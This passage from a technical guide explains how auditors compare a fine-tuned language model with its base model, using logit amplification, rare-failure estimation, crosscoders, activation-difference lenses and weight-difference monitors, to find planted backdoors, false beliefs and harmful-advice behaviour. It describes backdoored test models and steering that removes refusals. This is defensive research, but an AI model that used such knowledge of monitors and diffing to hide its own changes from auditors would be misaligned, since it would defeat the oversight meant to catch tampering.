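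#### What amplification and the filter contribute

The researchers also varied the strength and the filter on two models. Each score below is an average over the five topics. The default filter is 0.1, and a filter of 0.5 removes every token less than half as likely as the most likely one.

| Strength | Filter | Gemma 3 1B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 2.84 | 3.13 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 3.71 | 1.82 |
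| 1 | None | 3.60 | 3.96 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 4.31 | 3.49 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 3.89 | 1.00 |
| 2 | None | 3.02 | 4.36 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 4.44 | 4.11 |
| 10 | None | 2.78 | 3.27 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 4.49 | 3.62 |

With the default filter, removing amplification lowers the small model's score from 4.31 to 3.71 and the large model's from 3.49 to 1.82. So most of the small model's result comes from sampling plain text after a vague opening, which an auditor can do with the fine-tuned model alone. Amplification matters much more for the large model, but the filter causes part of the drop, since the large model scores 3.13 without amplification or a filter.

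In the three-token example, a filter setting of 0.5 puts the cutoff at half of 0.60, or 0.30. That removes token C, whose probability fine-tuning raised fourfold, and leaves only A. Amplification cannot bring back a token that the filter has removed. Brzozowski and colleagues suggest that the 32-billion-parameter model spreads its probability over more words, so words specific to the fine-tuning fall below the cutoff more often.

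The small model, by contrast, does worse without the filter. At strength 10 it scores 2.78 without one and 4.49 with the default, because the filter keeps improbable tokens from dominating the text. No single setting was best for both models. A run takes seconds or minutes, so an auditor can try strengths 1 and 2 with and without the filter and compare the texts.

### The invented Dr. Elena Rodriguez

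CDD also recovered a fictional expert, "Dr. Elena Rodriguez", whom nobody had meant to plant. She appeared in texts from all the models and on all five topics, variously as a cake researcher, an official on a drug committee, a software executive, a political scientist and an expert on ancient concrete. Anthropic's Claude models had written the training documents and had repeatedly used that name for an expert.

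Brzozowski and colleagues searched the documents for her name and compared the results with 200 amplified texts on each topic.

| Topic | Training documents with her name | Amplified texts with her name |
|---|---|---|
| Drug approval | 56.0% | 48.0% |
| Code comments | 52.9% | 35.5% |
| Roman concrete | 43.2% | 13.5% |
| Kansas vote | 24.6% | 25.0% |
| Baking | 0.5% | 49.0% |

An auditor could use such a name to work out where training data came from. In 6 of the 20 descriptions, the language model reading the texts described the data as synthetic or fabricated, though it had not been told this. One clue was that the same person kept appearing in incompatible professions.

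The frequency of a detail in amplified text is not a reliable guide to its frequency in the training data. In the baking example, one woman's name was in one training document in 200 but in almost half of the outputs. The researchers suspect that a different version of the document generator was involved, but could not confirm this from the published files. If the company with the customer-service model found a person's name in half of its amplified texts, it could not conclude that half of the contractor's documents mentioned that person.

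Details need similar caution. One baking text gave 450°F as the method's own recommended oven temperature, which matches the planted claims, but another attributed that temperature to traditional recipes. Some texts also specified a quarter cup of vinegar, an amount missing from the list of planted claims. Without the training documents, an auditor cannot tell whether the model remembered such a detail or made it up. A claim that recurs after several different openings is a better lead than one that appears once, but the auditor still has to ask the ordinary model about it.

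### Choosing a strength

Goodfire used strengths of 0.3, 1 and 20 in its three experiments. It used 20 for a model that had completed only 5% of its training, because the logits had barely moved. The same strength would have been excessive later in the run. Goodfire recommends adjusting the strength to the size of the logit differences, and balancing the increase in rare behaviour against the coherence of the text.

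Amplification strengths are therefore not comparable between models. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, use KL divergence as a common scale. They amplified six fine-tunes of one model and measured how often each wrote a particular kind of insecure code. The failure rates followed six different curves when plotted against strength, but the curves nearly coincided when plotted against the KL divergence of the amplified model from the base model. Computing the divergence requires no labeled outputs.

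As a control, the auditor can amplify the harmless reference models from the section on detecting changes until they diverge from the base model as much as the amplified suspect does. If these models also start insulting users at that point, the suspect's insults are not evidence against it.

Kocher and colleagues point out that if the relevant words are still very improbable after fine-tuning, the amplification strength needed to make them appear may be high enough to make the text incoherent. Diff Mining can still list those words because neither model has to write them. Both methods need the same access to token probabilities.

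### How often the behaviour really occurs

Amplification overstates how common a behaviour is by an unknown factor. Goodfire measured an amplified rate of 1 in 50 for the backdoored model, where the ordinary rate was 1 in 5,000. For OLMo, a behaviour with an amplified rate of 1 in 25 never appeared in 50,000 ordinary replies, which puts its ordinary rate below about 1 in 17,000 with 95% confidence.

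The simplest next step is to sample the ordinary fine-tuned model on the prompts where amplification revealed something. When the behaviour is too rare for that, the auditor can estimate its rate from the amplified replies by importance sampling. Each reply $y_i$ that shows the behaviour counts only in proportion to how likely the ordinary model was to write it:

$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i\,:\,y_i \text{ shows it}} \frac{p_F(y_i \mid x)}{p_\alpha(y_i \mid x)}$$

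Here $n$ is the number of amplified replies and $p_\alpha$ is the amplified model's probability. If 100 of 1,000 replies show the behaviour, and each of those 100 is 1,000 times less likely under the ordinary model, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.001, or 1 in 10,000. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sampled from deliberately unsafe versions of a model and matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies.

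Another approach is to measure how often the behaviour occurs at amplification strengths where it is common, then extrapolate back to the original model. Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, mixed the logits of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with those of a version that no longer refused harmful requests. As they moved the mix towards the original model, the logarithm of the compliance rate fell roughly in a straight line. They extended this line to identify the requests that the original model would occasionally comply with, using up to 30 times fewer replies than direct sampling. The test involved sorting requests into two groups, which is easier than estimating each rate accurately.

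Reichherzer and colleagues get the slope of the line from a single strength. For any given reply, the rate at which its log-probability changes with strength is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \alpha} \log p_\alpha(y \mid x) = \sum_t \Big( \Delta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \sum_v p_\alpha(v \mid x, y_{<t})\, \Delta(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \Big)$$

Each term in the sum is a token's log-ratio minus the average log-ratio at that position. The mean of this sum over the replies that show the behaviour is exactly the slope of the log of the behaviour's rate with respect to strength. If 12% of replies show the behaviour and the slope is 2, then lowering the strength by 4 gives an estimated rate of 0.12 × $e^{-8}$, or about 1 in 25,000.

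The researchers applied this to models fine-tuned to write secure code, amplifying toward the insecure code that training had suppressed. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate measured by direct sampling. A batch of about 1,000 labelled replies was enough to estimate rates near 1 in 100,000, though finding a suitable amplification strength required additional unlabelled replies. The experiments covered only one 8-billion-parameter model, fixed prompts and short programs, so the estimates could be less accurate for long conversations.

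Both approaches can go wrong if the amplified model fails in different ways from the ordinary one. In one coding task, none of the 21 failures found by direct sampling matched a failing program in the amplified batch. Importance sampling gave a failure rate about 1/77 of the directly measured one, while extrapolation's estimate was only 31% too high. But extrapolation can also miss a kind of failure. A comment on Pernice and Aranguri's post gives the example of a model that calls users "numbskull" once in a million replies and "buffoon" once in 100,000. If the less safe version almost always uses "numbskull", extrapolation will miss "buffoon", even though the original model says it ten times as often.

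## Tracing a shifted token to internal features with crosscoders

In the earlier comparison of Gemma 2 2B with its chat version, the chat model wrote "you" as part of a refusal at a position where the base model expected a quotation mark. The log-ratio measures this disagreement but does not explain it. An auditor with both models' weights can examine the activations from which each model computed its logits and look for what favours "you".

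### Sparse dictionaries

An activation in Gemma 2 2B is a vector of 2,304 numbers, and each number on its own seldom has a clear meaning. Many researchers think that models represent concepts as directions in the space of these vectors, and that a model can represent more concepts than the space has dimensions because only a few concepts matter at any one token.

A sparse dictionary, or sparse autoencoder, is a small network meant to recover those directions. Researchers train it to express each activation as a sum of a few entries from a long list. Each entry is a feature, with a fixed direction and an activation that measures how strongly it is present at a given position. Researchers work out what a feature represents by reading the texts on which it is most active. They test its effect by steering, which means adding its direction to the model's activations while the model writes.

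In 2024 a team at Anthropic used such dictionaries to study models with backdoors, with a method called stage-wise diffing. They continued training the base model's dictionary on the fine-tuning data and the fine-tuned model's activations, then looked for features that had changed. Auditors usually lack the fine-tuning data, and most later work has used crosscoders instead.

### How a crosscoder compares two models

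Separate dictionaries for two models would contain different lists of features, with no obvious way to match them. The crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, learns one list for both. At each position it reads the activations of the base model, $h_B(x)$, and the fine-tuned model, $h_F(x)$, and computes a single activation $f_j(x)$ for each feature $j$. It then reconstructs each model's activation separately:

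$$\hat h_B(x) = b_B + \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^B \qquad\qquad \hat h_F(x) = b_F + \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^F$$

The vectors $d_j^B$ and $d_j^F$ are the feature's decoder vectors, one for each model, and $b_B$ and $b_F$ are constants. The two models share the feature's activation, but its decoder vectors can differ in length and direction. Training minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|h_B - \hat h_B\|^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\|h_F - \hat h_F\|^2 + \mu \sum_j f_j(x)\left(\|d_j^B\| + \|d_j^F\|\right)$$

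The squared terms penalise inaccurate reconstruction. The last term, the L1 penalty, keeps most features inactive by increasing the loss in proportion to each feature's activation and the lengths of its decoder vectors.

If a concept exists only in the fine-tuned model, the base model's decoder vector has nothing to reconstruct, and the penalty shrinks it to zero. The relative decoder norm turns this into a score:

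$$R_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|d_j^F\| - \|d_j^B\|}{\max(\|d_j^F\|, \|d_j^B\|)}\right)$$

A score of 1 means only the fine-tuned model uses the feature, 0 means only the base model does, and 0.5 means both use it equally. If the feature's decoder vector has a length of 4 in the fine-tuned model and 1 in the base model, the score is 0.875. Some papers instead use the fine-tuned model's share of the combined length, which is 0.8 here.

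### Why shared features can look new

In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) trained a crosscoder with 73,728 features on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. Of these features, 3,176 were "chat-only", with scores of at least 0.9. Relatively few had a recognisable meaning, which the researchers traced to two errors that the L1 penalty allows.

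In complete shrinkage, the penalty reduces the base model's decoder vector for a concept to zero because the concept is weak in that model. Suppose a feature has an activation of 1 and $\mu$ is 1. The concept contributes a vector of length 3 to the fine-tuned model's activation and a vector of length 0.8 to the base model's activation. A base decoder vector of length 0.8 would remove an error of ½ × 0.8² = 0.32 but add a penalty of 0.8. Any shorter vector would also add more penalty than the error it removed, so training sets the length to zero. The fine-tuned model's decoder vector shrinks only from 3 to 2. The feature's score is therefore 1, although the base model has the concept at 27% of the fine-tuned model's strength.

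In latent decoupling, the crosscoder splits a shared concept into two features. A single shared feature with an activation of 5 and two decoder vectors of length 1 has a penalty of 5 × (1 + 1) = 10. A base-only feature and a chat-only feature could reconstruct the same activations with the same penalty, 5 × 1 + 5 × 1 = 10. Training therefore doesn't favor the shared feature, and an auditor who finds the chat-only one could wrongly conclude that fine-tuning introduced the concept.

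Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of chat-only and base-only features with nearly the same direction. In 60% of these pairs, the two features were mostly active on different texts. For those pairs, fine-tuning may have changed when the model uses an existing concept rather than created a new one.

#### Checking a feature against the base model

To detect both errors, the researchers developed a test called Latent Scaling. It asks how much of a feature's fine-tuned decoder vector is present in each model, by finding the multiplier $\beta$ that minimises

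$$\sum_i \left\| \beta f_j(x_i)\, d_j^F - y(x_i) \right\|^2$$

where $y$ is a part of the model's activation. Dividing the base model's $\beta$ by the fine-tuned model's gives a ratio that is near 0 for a new feature and near 1 for a shared one.

For complete shrinkage, $y$ is what the other features fail to reconstruct. In the example above, $\beta$ is 0.8/2 = 0.4 for the base model and 3/2 = 1.5 for the fine-tuned one, so the ratio is 0.27. For latent decoupling, $y$ is the crosscoder's reconstruction. In that example the ratio is 1, because another feature reconstructs the same concept in the base model. Minder and colleagues accepted a feature as specific to the chat model if its shrinkage ratio was below 0.2 and its decoupling ratio was below 0.5.

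### Replacing the penalty

BatchTopK, a different way of keeping features inactive, largely removes both errors. It keeps only the strongest features in each batch of text, an average of 100 per token in the Gemma experiment, and sets the rest to zero. It has no penalty on length, so deleting a short decoder vector for the base model no longer improves the training score. It also discourages splitting a shared concept, because the split uses two of the 100 places instead of one.

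The table below counts the features with scores of at least 0.9. A false one has a Latent Scaling ratio above 0.6.

| Models compared | L1 penalty: features found | Of which false | BatchTopK: features found | Of which false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 2,132 | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 1,071 | 17 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 1,210 | 97 | 13 |
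| Gemma 2 2B chat, before and after medical training | 246 | 235 | 0 | 0 |
| A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model, before and after further reinforcement learning | 59 | 58 | 0 | 0 |

A third of Gemma's chat-only features passed this loose test, but most of those failed a stricter one, which required both ratios to be below 0.2. Only 13 of the 3,176 features passed the stricter test, compared with 301 of the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest scores.

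The surviving BatchTopK features were often specific. One was active when the user stated something false. Another had an activation of 57 on "When were you scared?" but only 16 on "When are people scared?", so it mainly responded to questions about the model itself. A third was active when a user expressed dislike of French people but not when a user asked how to build a bomb, so it distinguishes between reasons for refusing.

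The zeros in the last two rows matter more to an auditor. Most audits concern a chat model that somebody has trained further. On both such pairs, BatchTopK produced no false leads, but by the usual score it produced no leads at all. Part of the reason is that the dictionary has room for a limited number of features. As Minder and colleagues explain, a shared feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model reduces it by 1.2 in total, so it takes priority over a feature that reduces the error by 1.0 in only one model. They tried choosing the strongest features separately for each model, but this increased decoupling and did not yield more features specific to the chat model.

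### How much of the difference the features account for

A feature can be real and specific to the fine-tuned model but have little effect on what the model writes. To measure the effect, Minder and colleagues took the base model's activations at the middle layer, added the contributions of chosen features, and passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They then computed the KL divergence between this hybrid's predictions and the chat model's. Even with no features added, the hybrid has the chat model's upper layers, so the starting gap differs from the gap between the base and chat models that an auditor would measure.

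On 512 conversations, adding every feature closed 59% of this gap over whole answers and 78% near the start (tokens 2 to 10). The L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders did almost equally well, but the relative decoder norm identified the features responsible only with BatchTopK. There, the higher-scoring half of the 3,176 top features closed 50% of the early gap, and the other half closed 6%. With the L1 penalty, the higher-scoring half did no better than the lower-scoring half, and finding the important features required ranking them by Latent Scaling.

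The crosscoder also missed a great deal. Over whole answers, the researchers closed slightly more of the gap by adding only the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder had failed to reconstruct than by adding the features. Near the start of an answer, where safety training tends to have its largest effect, the features did much better than the unreconstructed part. An auditor who read every feature could therefore still miss a behaviour that appears late in a long reply.

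Forty percent of the chat-only features were active mainly on the template markers around messages. Copying the chat model's activations only at those markers closed about as much of the gap as adding the more chat-specific half of the features. A crosscoder trained only on plain web text would probably miss this part of the change.

### Dictionaries of the difference

Some of the same researchers tried a simpler approach, training an ordinary BatchTopK dictionary on the difference $h_F - h_B$. The subtraction cancels what the two models have in common, so it does not take up features in the dictionary. In a similar test on Gemma, this dictionary's features closed 88% of the gap over whole answers, compared with about 60% for the crosscoder, and the part it failed to reconstruct closed only 30%. A version with just 2,304 features still closed 82%.

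A difference dictionary is therefore a better starting point than a standard crosscoder for explaining why a fine-tuned model behaves differently. However, subtraction discards how strong a concept was in the base model. A rise from 0 to 3 and a rise from 2 to 5 produce the same difference, so the auditor has to examine the base model separately to find out whether the concept was new.

### From a position to a feature

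The dictionary contains thousands of features, and dozens may be active at the position where the auditor found a large shift. The researchers who studied the "you" example trained a difference dictionary with about 18,000 features on the middle layer of the two Gemma models. They used the following procedure to choose between features:

1. Run both models on the same text and pick a position with a high KL divergence.
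2. For each feature direction $v$, calculate how the divergence would begin to change if a small amount $\lambda$ of $v$ were added to the base model's activation:

$$A(v) = \left.\frac{\partial}{\partial \lambda}\, D\big(p_B^{\lambda v} \,\|\, p_F\big)\right|_{\lambda = 0}$$

3. Pick the feature with the most negative value, since adding it moves the base model's prediction towards the fine-tuned model's fastest.
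4. Add that feature to the base model at a larger strength and check whether its prediction really changes.

Step 2 takes one backward pass through the base model instead of 18,000 separate runs. The pass gives the gradient of the divergence with respect to the activation, and $A(v)$ is the dot product of that gradient with $v$.

In the example, adding the chosen feature made the base model predict "you" with a probability of 0.9 and halved the divergence. The other half remained because the models still assigned different probabilities to other tokens.

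Step 4 is necessary because a derivative describes only the effect of a very small change. If $A(v)$ is -0.2 nats per unit of strength, a straight-line estimate for a strength of 5 is a reduction of 1 nat. The real curve could flatten or turn upwards well before that strength, and a feature with a smaller slope at zero could have a larger effect at full strength. Two features could also work only in combination, and their separate slopes would then predict their combined effect poorly.

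The procedure also works in reverse, from a feature to tokens. For a given feature, the researchers collected the high-divergence positions where its slope was among the three most negative, and listed the tokens whose probabilities had risen or fallen most there. For one feature, the probability of "concerns" fell most in several contexts. To test this, they took a greeting in which the assistant offers to help "with any questions" and had it continued by a hybrid of the base model's lower layers and the chat model's upper layers. The hybrid added "or concerns" in 42% of 1,000 samples, and steering with the feature reduced this to 2%. So a feature can suppress a phrase instead of adding one, which a list of only the tokens that became likelier would not show.

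These are hand-picked examples from a two-week project, so they show that the procedure can work but not how often it does. An auditor should repeat the procedure at several positions where the same word's probability shifted, and trust a feature more if it appears in most of those positions.

### Narrow fine-tunes

A crosscoder can also learn the difference between the models as an additional goal. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, designed one for fine-tunes on a single narrow subject, where an ordinary crosscoder has little incentive to represent the small change. They reserve 20% of the dictionary for shared features. The other 80%, the set $N$, must also reconstruct the difference without help from the shared features, through an extra term in the loss:

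$$\Big\| (h_F - h_B) - \sum_{j \in N} f_j(x)\,\big(d_j^F - d_j^B\big) \Big\|^2$$

The researchers also change the crosscoder's training text. They take 200,000 general prompts, have the base model answer half and the fine-tuned model answer the rest, and run both models on all the answers. The text then includes contexts that the fine-tuned model tends to create, even if nobody knows what it was fine-tuned on. These answers make up about 20 million of the 200 million training tokens.

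The researchers tried the method on ten models. Six gave harmful advice after narrow training on bad medical, financial or sports advice, two treated planted falsehoods as true, one hid a secret word, and one favoured cats after training on number sequences. For each model, they examined the three features with the highest relative decoder norms. They counted a success if steering with a feature affected the behaviour and the texts that activated the feature matched the training.

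Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models, while a crosscoder with a reserved block of shared features but no difference term succeeded on six. Ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded on four when 400 features could be active per token. With 200, they succeeded on four or five (Kassem and colleagues give both numbers). In the model with false baking beliefs, the leading feature was active on words such as "cake", "butter", "freezing" and "450". The base model correctly denied that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, but said that they do when the researchers added this feature. For the cat-loving model, steering had weak and inconsistent effects unless the prompt asked about favourite animals.

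The perfect score needs two qualifications. By default, Kassem and colleagues included the fine-tuning data in the crosscoder's training text where it was available, but an outside auditor would not have that data. They got similar results without it, but report this for only two settings. The paper also calls the older methods' failures "false positives", although they were misses. An auditor needs the false alarm rate, meaning how often the method would produce a convincing feature for a harmless model.

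The closest thing to such a test used two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. All the features in $N$ scored between 0.492 and 0.506, and none passed the checks. But this is the easiest case, because identical models have no difference to reconstruct. A harmless fine-tune would also change the activations, which would give the three highest-ranked features something to represent. The company with the customer-service model should train a second Delta-Crosscoder on one of its own harmless reference models before treating a high-ranking feature as suspicious.

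Kassem and colleagues also compared their features with the Activation Difference Lens (ADL). A language model was given the texts for each feature and the replies produced by steering with it, and guessed what the training had been about. It scored about the same as ADL's best published results for harmful advice and false beliefs, equal for the secret word, and lower for the cat preference. The published ADL scores came from an agent that could also question the fine-tuned model, so the comparison does not show which method's raw output is more informative.

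### Models with different architectures

Computing log-ratios for single tokens requires the two models to share a tokenizer, and subtracting their activations requires vectors of the same length with matching directions. A crosscoder requires neither, because it has separate decoder vectors for each model. An auditor could therefore use one when a supplier will not say which base model it started from, or has replaced one model family with another.

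In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Qwen3 8B. Where the models' tokenizers split a word differently, they paired the shortest stretches of text that matched and used the activation of the last token in each. This fully aligned 99.2% of 1,000 sample texts.

The dedicated-feature crosscoder reserves 5% of its 131,072 features for each model in advance and shares the other 90% between them. It fixes each reserved feature's decoder vector at zero for the other model. Qwen's 5% contained a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's positions. When this feature was amplified, Qwen produced propaganda about Tiananmen Square instead of refusing to discuss it. When it was suppressed, Qwen answered more truthfully. Llama's 5% contained a feature for American exceptionalism. A standard crosscoder found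 only a less exclusive version of the Chinese feature.

In a second comparison, the researchers unexpectedly found a feature in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B for refusing requests on copyright grounds. When they amplified it, the model cited copyright in refusing to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Suppressing it stopped the model from refusing requests for copyrighted text, but the model mostly invented the text instead of reciting it.

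The design makes false positives likely because the 5% share gives each model 6,554 exclusive features, however many distinctive concepts it has. Jiralerspong and Bricken measured the effect on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one model. Their crosscoder recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder, but it also generally labelled more shared concepts or meaningless directions as exclusive. In the real models, most exclusive features did not match a meaningful difference in behaviour. The researchers accept these false positives because an auditor can use steering to rule them out, but cannot investigate a feature the crosscoder missed.

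Results also varied between training runs. Across five runs with different random seeds or shares of exclusive features, the broad Chinese feature appeared every time, the American exceptionalism feature four times, and narrower features, such as one about Taiwan's sovereignty, two or three times. If an auditor trains only one crosscoder and finds no relevant feature, that is only weak evidence that the model has none.

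The dedicated design is probably the wrong choice for comparing a fine-tuned model with its base. In preliminary tests on such pairs, Jiralerspong and Bricken found "mirror features", which are similar features that appear in both models' exclusive sets, much like the decoupled pairs in Gemma. The labels can be unclear even for unrelated models. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compared a standard dense model with a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, and found no clear separation into shared and exclusive features.

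### When features are worth the cost

A token list can show that "sorry" became more likely, but not whether the model now apologises for mistakes, refuses requests or gives in to pressure. An auditor can distinguish these cases by reading the texts that activate a feature, and test them by adding or removing the feature's direction. For the customer-service model, a feature that is active when customers state something false would be a good place to look for sycophancy. If removing it changed how often the model corrected them, the auditor would have evidence that the feature influences this behaviour.

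Minder and colleagues point out that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a concept created by fine-tuning from an old one that the model has started using in different contexts. Producing a behaviour by steering also does not show that the fine-tuned model would produce it on its own. When Kassem and colleagues added harmful-advice features to base models, the models began to give bad advice that they would not otherwise have given.

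Using a crosscoder takes much more computing than producing a token list. Diff Mining runs each model on about 30,000 tokens at its default settings, while the crosscoders here used 100 to 200 million. Jiralerspong and Bricken spent about 24 hours on three H100 graphics processors collecting activations for each pair of models, and another 24 hours on one H100 training each crosscoder, for a total of about 96 processor-hours per run. Storing 100 million activations of 4,096 numbers at 16-bit precision takes about 0.8 terabytes per model. Describing the features automatically took around 500,000 queries to Claude Opus 4.1 for each experiment, although an auditor who examines only the top few features, as Kassem and colleagues did, can avoid most of these queries.

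Kempf and colleagues found that comparing sampled replies did about as well as comparing internal features, so more computation does not guarantee a better description of the change. Most auditors should start with token lists and amplified text, and train a dictionary only if these leave an important shift unexplained. For a model and its own base, a difference dictionary or a Delta-Crosscoder is the better option, and it should be trained on text that includes chat templates and replies from both models. Auditors should plan for at least one repeat with another seed and one harmless reference model, which together more than double the processor time. The repeat can reuse the stored activations, but the reference model needs new ones.

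## Reading average activations and weight changes

A crosscoder has to learn thousands of features before an auditor can look at any of them. An auditor who has both models' weights can instead read the average difference between the models' activations, or subtract one set of weights from the other, which requires no input text.

### The Activation Difference Lens

Earlier sections compared other methods with the Activation Difference Lens (ADL). *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* sets out its steps:

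1. Take 10,000 texts from a general collection and keep the first five tokens of each.
2. Run both models on them. At the middle layer, subtract the base model's activation from the fine-tuned model's at each position.
3. Average these differences over all texts, separately for each of the five positions.
4. Translate each of the five averages into tokens.
5. Add an enlarged copy of each average to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers 20 ordinary chat prompts, and compare the answers with its usual ones.

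If $h^F_j(x_i)$ and $h^B_j(x_i)$ are the two models' activations at position $j$ of text $x_i$, step 3 computes

$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left( h^F_j(x_i) - h^B_j(x_i) \right)$$

Averaging preserves a shift that is the same on every text. ADL cannot detect a shift that points one way on half of the texts and the opposite way on the other half, because it cancels out in the average.

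Step 4 uses two tools, the logit lens and Patchscope. The logit lens applies the model's final output step to the vector, as if it had come from the last layer. Patchscope gives the model a prompt that repeats words, such as "man → man", "1135 → 1135" and "hello → hello", followed by a question mark. The software replaces the activation at the question mark with the vector and records which tokens the model predicts next. The right size for the vector isn't known in advance, so the software tries 30 sizes, and a language model picks the most coherent list of tokens. For a Gemma model trained on false baking advice, "Culinary" came first.

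Step 5 produces text. When the researchers asked a model trained on risky financial advice for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about high-growth stocks instead. The software searches for the greatest strength at which at least eight of ten sampled answers still make sense.

ADL needs the activations of both models, but it gives the auditor a direction inside the model, which token probabilities do not provide. The auditor can add or remove that direction to test what it does.

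#### Results on narrow test models

The researchers tried ADL on 33 test models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false claims from synthetic documents, six gave harmful advice, six hid a secret word in a guessing game, and one had learned a preference for cats from number sequences. At the best of the five positions, an average of 20% to 80% of the top 20 Patchscope tokens were relevant to the training, depending on the type of test model.

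As in the Diff Mining comparison, an agent based on GPT-5 described what each model had learned, and a language model graded the description from 1 to 5. Descriptions generally got a 2 for identifying the broad subject and a higher grade if they also included details.

| Agent | Prompts it could send to both models | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ADL results | 5 | 91% | 30% |
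| With ADL results | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Without ADL results | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The agent without ADL did well on the guessing-game models, whose responses openly discuss the game. ADL helped most with models that did not reveal what they had learned without being asked.

The method also works to some extent with the wrong base model. In a test on ten models with false beliefs, the researchers subtracted the activations of the original pretrained model instead of those of the chat model they had fine-tuned. The difference then also included the effects of all the chat training, but the agent's grades did not change significantly. An auditor who has only an early version of the suspect model may still be able to identify what a narrow fine-tune taught it.

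### Why narrow test models are easy to read

The last result is convenient for an auditor but also suspicious. Chat training changes a model far more broadly than training on 40,000 documents about one subject, yet that subject still dominated the average difference.

The researchers attribute this to overfitting, because a constant shift towards baking lowers the training loss if every example is about baking. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activation that lies along $\bar\delta$ with the corresponding part of the base model's activation. Predictions on the fine-tuning documents became worse in all three models, so the shift helps on those documents. On ordinary web text, predictions improved in two of the three models, so the shift does harm there. For the third, a Gemma model, the effect on web text was no larger than that of replacing the activation along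 comparable random directions.

To find out how much unrelated text removes the trace, the researchers kept the 40,000 synthetic documents and added up to 80,000 pretraining texts. Even one pretraining text for every ten documents weakened the trace considerably. With equal amounts of each, no agent averaged a grade above 2. At two pretraining texts per document, steering had almost no effect beyond the baseline, although a few relevant tokens remained in a Qwen model's lists.

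A weaker trace did not always mean weaker behaviour. Belief in the false claims fell along with the trace in a small Llama model, but fell much less in the Qwen and Gemma models. Training on fewer documents also reduced the trace, and weakened the planted belief to a similar degree. A model may therefore have learned something from fine-tuning even if ADL finds no trace of it.

The researchers also looked at less artificial training. In three comparisons between a pretrained model and its chat version, they found no clear trace of the chat training except at one position, where a grader marked seven Chinese phrases, such as "under the condition", as relevant. These phrases may mean nothing. Adapting three vision-language models to biomedical, food and satellite images left a faint trace. An agent that had only the ADL results still described these models better than an agent that could send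 50 prompts, but the prompts could not include images, which put any agent that relied on them at a disadvantage.

These results are the researchers' main evidence for their objection that narrowly trained test models are poor stand-ins for real ones. The objection also applies to tests of methods other than ADL. Brzozowski and colleagues measured Contrastive Decoding Diffing on models trained on the same five sets of false claims, and Delta-Crosscoder's ten successes also came from narrow fine-tunes. The detection rates from these tests apply to models in which nearly every training example concerned the planted subject. They are little evidence of how well the methods would detect a behaviour that took up 1% of the data. The methods may also rank differently on such diluted data, since unrelated text weakens ADL more than Diff Mining.

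Some real fine-tunes are narrow, however, and someone who wants to plant a behaviour with little effort may well train only on examples of it. The customer-service model is probably an intermediate case. All of its training examples concern customers, so ADL would probably return words such as "refund" and "delivery", and a preference for one courier firm in a few examples might not show up among them. The company can test this by adding a known behaviour to 1% of the data for one of its own reference models and checking whether the method finds it.

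### Subtracting the weights

Activations depend on the text an auditor chooses, whereas the weights contain the whole change whether or not any text brings it out. But a weight difference is hard to read because it consists of millions or billions of numbers.

Singular value decomposition reduces each matrix of differences to an ordered list of directions:

$$W_F - W_B = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

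If the matrix receives an input $a$, the change adds $\sum_i \sigma_i (v_i^{\top} a)\, u_i$ to its output. Each $v_i$ is a pattern in the input, $u_i$ is the direction added to the output when that pattern is present, and $\sigma_i$ is the strength. For example, if there is only one term, with $v = (1, 0)$, $u = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $\sigma = 3$, an input of (2, 5) adds 3 × 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.6, 4.8). The second number in the input has no effect on this addition. For a LoRA fine-tune of rank 8, at most eight terms per matrix are non-zero, and they describe the change exactly. After full fine-tuning there can be thousands, and the auditor keeps those with the largest $\sigma_i$.

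#### Watching live traffic

*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) uses these directions to monitor a model in use. The method takes the two matrices in each layer that write into the model's running activation, one in the attention block and one in the feed-forward block, and keeps the top 20 directions $u_i$ from each. For every token of incoming text, the monitor computes the cosine similarity between the activation and each direction. It tracks the range of values seen so far for each direction, flags any text that produces a value outside it, and then widens the range to include that value.

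False alarms become rarer as ordinary traffic accumulates. If $n$ texts come from the same source, the chance that the latest one sets a new high or low for a given direction is at most about $2/n$. With $t$ directions, the false alarm rate is at most about $2t/n$. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so this bound drops below 1% after about 256,000 texts. The actual rate is usually lower, because several directions often flag the same text.

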